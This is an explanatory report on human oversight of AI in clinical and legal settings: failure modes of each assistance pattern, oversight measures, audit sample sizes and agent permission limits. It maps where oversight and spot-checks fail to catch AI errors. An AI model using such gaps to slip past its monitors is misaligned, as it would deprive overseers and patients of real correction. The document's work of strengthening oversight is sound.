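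The fourth claim has some support. The law firm Reed Smith reports that many UK organisations said people reviewed their automated recruitment decisions, which would exempt those decisions from the legal restrictions, but that the reviews were often inconsistent or superficial. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also cites evidence of inconsistent human involvement. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an interviewee complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI system once somebody is checking it.

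The second claim is too general. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the risk score, but the Dane County judge did not. People also corrected an AI well on bird images but poorly on hotel reviews. Whether someone can oversee a system depends on the task, their skill and what the interface shows them. Green's practical demand still holds, though, because an agency can't know how well its overseers perform without testing them.

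The law also arguably requires more than someone's presence. According to National Law Review, routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough. Article 14 also treats oversight as an addition to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so having an overseer doesn't excuse failing to meet them. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws don't adequately address the quality of oversight or how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

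Blame doesn't have to fall on the overseer either, since the Dutch regulator fined Uber and not an employee. But the case might have been harder to prove if Uber had paid someone to click "approve" on every suspension, because the regulator would then have needed evidence of what that person looked at.

Some people also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Mills & Reeve conclude from the Uber case that a person should be available when someone thinks an automated decision is unfair. A driver may have an explanation for a low rating that the system cannot record. An employee can listen to the explanation and correct the decision without being better than the system at predicting fraud.

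Recent experiments suggest that tools meant to help overseers can have unexpected effects. Chiatti and colleagues studied how people use AI answers about videos. They gave some participants an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in each video to inspect, while others saw only text. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 80 times as high for participants with the graph (95% confidence interval 21 to 313). The size of the effect is very uncertain because the groups were small and uneven, assignment wasn't simply random, and participants only stated what they intended to do. The result is still a reason to test whether a tool for interpreting an AI's output makes people check the output more or just trust it more.

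### What can go wrong in each pattern

Each pattern tends to fail in its own way, so a hospital needs to know which one its clinicians use before it can choose what to monitor.

| Pattern | Likely failure | What to record | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The clinician accepts the answer without reading the scan | Whether she opened the scan, how long she viewed it, and each override | Delay the answer, or require a first reading on some cases |
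| AI-follow assistance | She never revises her first reading, or enters it carelessly | First reading, AI's answer and final decision | List the points of disagreement, and drop the first reading if it doesn't help |
| Secondary assistance | She misinterprets the information | The information shown and her decision | Explain what the information does and doesn't imply |
| Request-driven assistance | She doesn't ask when she needs help | Her requests, and her errors on cases where she made none | Prompt her when the AI strongly disagrees |
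| AI-guided dialogue | The AI's questions steer her away from an important fact | The questions, her replies and anything she adds unprompted | Let her add facts at any point, and ask what the questions missed |
| User-guided adjustment | Her correction turns a right answer into a wrong one | The AI's answer before and after each correction | Keep the original answer visible, and have a colleague check reversals |
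| Delegation | Nobody reads a case that the software got wrong | Who handled each case, and the rule that assigned it | Audit random cases, and require approval for irreversible actions |

Most of these changes are proposals based on how the patterns work. The two changes for AI-first assistance are forms of cognitive forcing, so they may also lead people to reject more of the AI's correct answers.

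The failures in request-driven assistance are hard to see because they happen when a clinician doesn't ask for help, which leaves no request in the log. To find them, the software has to process every scan in the background, even when nobody asks for its answer. The hospital can then check whether clinicians make more errors on the scans where they worked alone. If the software also prompts a clinician whenever its answer differs from the decision she has entered, the arrangement resembles AI-follow assistance, and she may learn to wait for the prompt instead of asking.

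In AI-guided dialogue, the transcript can look complete even when the conversation left out relevant information. For example, software assessing a wrist injury might ask where it hurts and how the patient fell, but never about earlier injuries. The clinician knows about an old break but answers only the questions asked. A reviewer who read the transcript would find a sensible reply to every question. Comparing the transcript with the patient's file would reveal the old break.

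The usual measures also miss harmful corrections. Suppose the software rightly returns "fracture", the clinician wrongly marks it as an old break, and the software changes its answer to "no fracture". She sends the patient home, and the log shows that she and the software agreed. An override rate would count this as acceptance, even though her correction caused the error. The hospital can find such cases only if it keeps the software's original answer.

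When a hospital delegates scans to software, it can't rely on the software to pass on every difficult case. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025) summarises *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). One of the myths is that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Most can't accurately detect their own limits. The hospital therefore also needs to check the scans that the software kept, including those it classified with high confidence.

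AI agents need limits on their actions as well as checks on their output. In October 2026, the ICO said that organisations should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). It also suggested registering each agent to an owner. An agent might book follow-up appointments freely but need a clinician's approval to cancel an operation. People may not apply such limits without prompting, since Shao and colleagues found that chatbot users criticised output less often on the highest-stakes tasks than on moderately important ones.

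Two precautions apply to every pattern. The log should record the software version, because an update can change how often the software is wrong. Woolley and colleagues cite a review which found that cancer trials persistently omitted this detail. Overseers also need to be able to disagree without fear of repercussions, one of the conditions in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight* (2025). If a clinician has to justify every override to her manager but never an acceptance, she has a reason to accept doubtful answers.

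### Three measures of oversight

Records of what people did don't show whether their oversight improved any decisions. To find out, a hospital can measure how accurate decisions are when people and the AI disagree, how often people catch known errors in test cases, and the error rate in random audits.

Accuracy in disagreements is how often the person is right when they and the AI differ. It usually has to exceed one half for overriding the AI to help. It is easiest to measure with AI-follow assistance, because the log contains both the clinician's and the AI's reading of every case. With AI-first assistance, the log shows only the disagreements that led to an override, so it misses cases where the clinician had doubts but accepted the AI's answer.

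One person may disagree with the software too rarely for a hospital to judge their overrides reliably. If a clinician overrides the software on 50 of 1,000 scans and is right on 30 of those 50, she is right in 60% of disagreements. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so even after 1,000 scans it is unclear whether her overrides help. The hospital could combine results from several clinicians, but the average might hide differences between them.

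It must also learn the right answers, for example from later scans. This could take longer than the six months that the AI Act requires organisations to keep logs. If a breast-screening clinic deleted its logs after six months, it couldn't match many interval cancers to the radiologist's reading and the software's output.

Test cases have right answers that are known in advance. The hospital mixes old scans that have wrong AI answers in with the current ones and counts how many of the errors a clinician catches. It also needs test cases where the AI is right, because a clinician who rejects every AI answer will catch every error.

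Suppose a clinician rejects 14 of the software's 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. She catches 70% of the errors and rejects 10% of the right answers. If the software is right on 950 of 1,000 real scans, at those rates she corrects 35 errors and introduces 95. The hospital would have fewer errors if she accepted every answer. The estimates are also rough, since the 95% interval for her detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

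Test cases can also mislead if the inserted errors are more obvious than real ones, because clinicians will seem better at catching errors than they are. Frequent tests may also make people more careful than usual. In Chiatti and colleagues' study, participants assigned to see deliberately wrong answers were less willing to delegate, although that comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for the graph. The hospital might welcome a permanent increase in care, but its results would no longer describe oversight without tests. The hospital must also remove the test cases before anyone treats a patient because of them.

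### Auditing delegated cases

When the software reports scans alone, there is no human reading to compare with its answer. The hospital can instead draw a random sample and have someone read those scans. If a share p of a large stream of reports is wrong, the probability that a sample of n includes at least one error is:

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a sample of 100 with 2% of reports wrong, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. With 0.5% wrong, it is only 39%.

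| Share of reports that are wrong | Chance that 100 cases include an error | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |

An error rate of 0.5% means 150 wrong reports in 30,000 scans. An audit of 100 scans would miss all of them 61% of the time. If it finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%.

Finding one error is weak evidence too. Suppose the hospital can accept an error rate of 0.5%. If it suspended the software after any audit that found an error, it would do so after about two audits in five even at that rate. Combining audits gives a clearer result, because twelve monthly audits of 100 would include six errors on average at a rate of 0.5% and 24 at 2%.

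These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 87% to 76% at the higher rate and from 39% to 30% at the lower. Auditors should therefore read the scan before they see the software's report, which might otherwise influence their check too. The hospital can also take extra samples from groups where it expects more errors, such as children, as long as it reports them separately from the random sample.

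Decisions delegated to AI remain automated even if people audit some of them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that ad hoc spot-checks aren't enough for meaningful human involvement, because some decisions receive no check. UK law requires an organisation that makes significant decisions without such involvement to tell people about them, and to let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The law is stricter for sensitive data, such as health data, so a hospital that let software clear patients without human involvement might need each patient's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

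### When a simpler arrangement is better

More exchange between a person and an AI system takes time and may not improve decisions. Since experiments have found no synergy on average, a hospital has to compare the time each arrangement takes with the errors it prevents. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 wrist scans.

| Arrangement | Errors | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, with an audit of 100 scans | 40 | 5 |
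| AI-first assistance | 35 | 50 |
| AI-first assistance with corrections and follow-up questions | 33 | 100 |

Adding a clinician who receives plain advice takes 45 extra hours and prevents five errors, or nine hours per error. Adding corrections and questions takes another 50 hours and prevents two more, or 25 hours per error. If the hospital could prevent an equally serious error elsewhere with 15 hours of staff time, it should choose plain advice. If that would take only five hours, it should delegate the scans, provided the law allows it. It should add corrections and questions only if preventing an error elsewhere would take more than 25 hours.

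Plain advice is often enough when a person can check the answer quickly and knows little that the AI doesn't. A longer exchange is more useful when the person has information that could change the answer, such as a patient's old injury. A hospital could therefore have its AI offer corrections on every scan but ask follow-up questions only when the patient's file mentions an earlier break.

Full delegation makes sense when the AI is at least as accurate as the available people, its errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, and audits can find them. Sorting old images into folders would qualify, but discharging patients might not. The EDPS checklist similarly allows lighter oversight for lower-risk processing but calls for more formal and fail-safe procedures where people's rights and freedoms are at high risk.

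Sometimes it is better not to use AI at all. A system that mostly repeats what clinicians already know can make them more confident without making them more accurate. Another system may be too unreliable to work alone, yet make errors that clinicians can't recognise. If tests show that clinicians do worse with the software than without it, the hospital should withdraw it until a redesign performs better.
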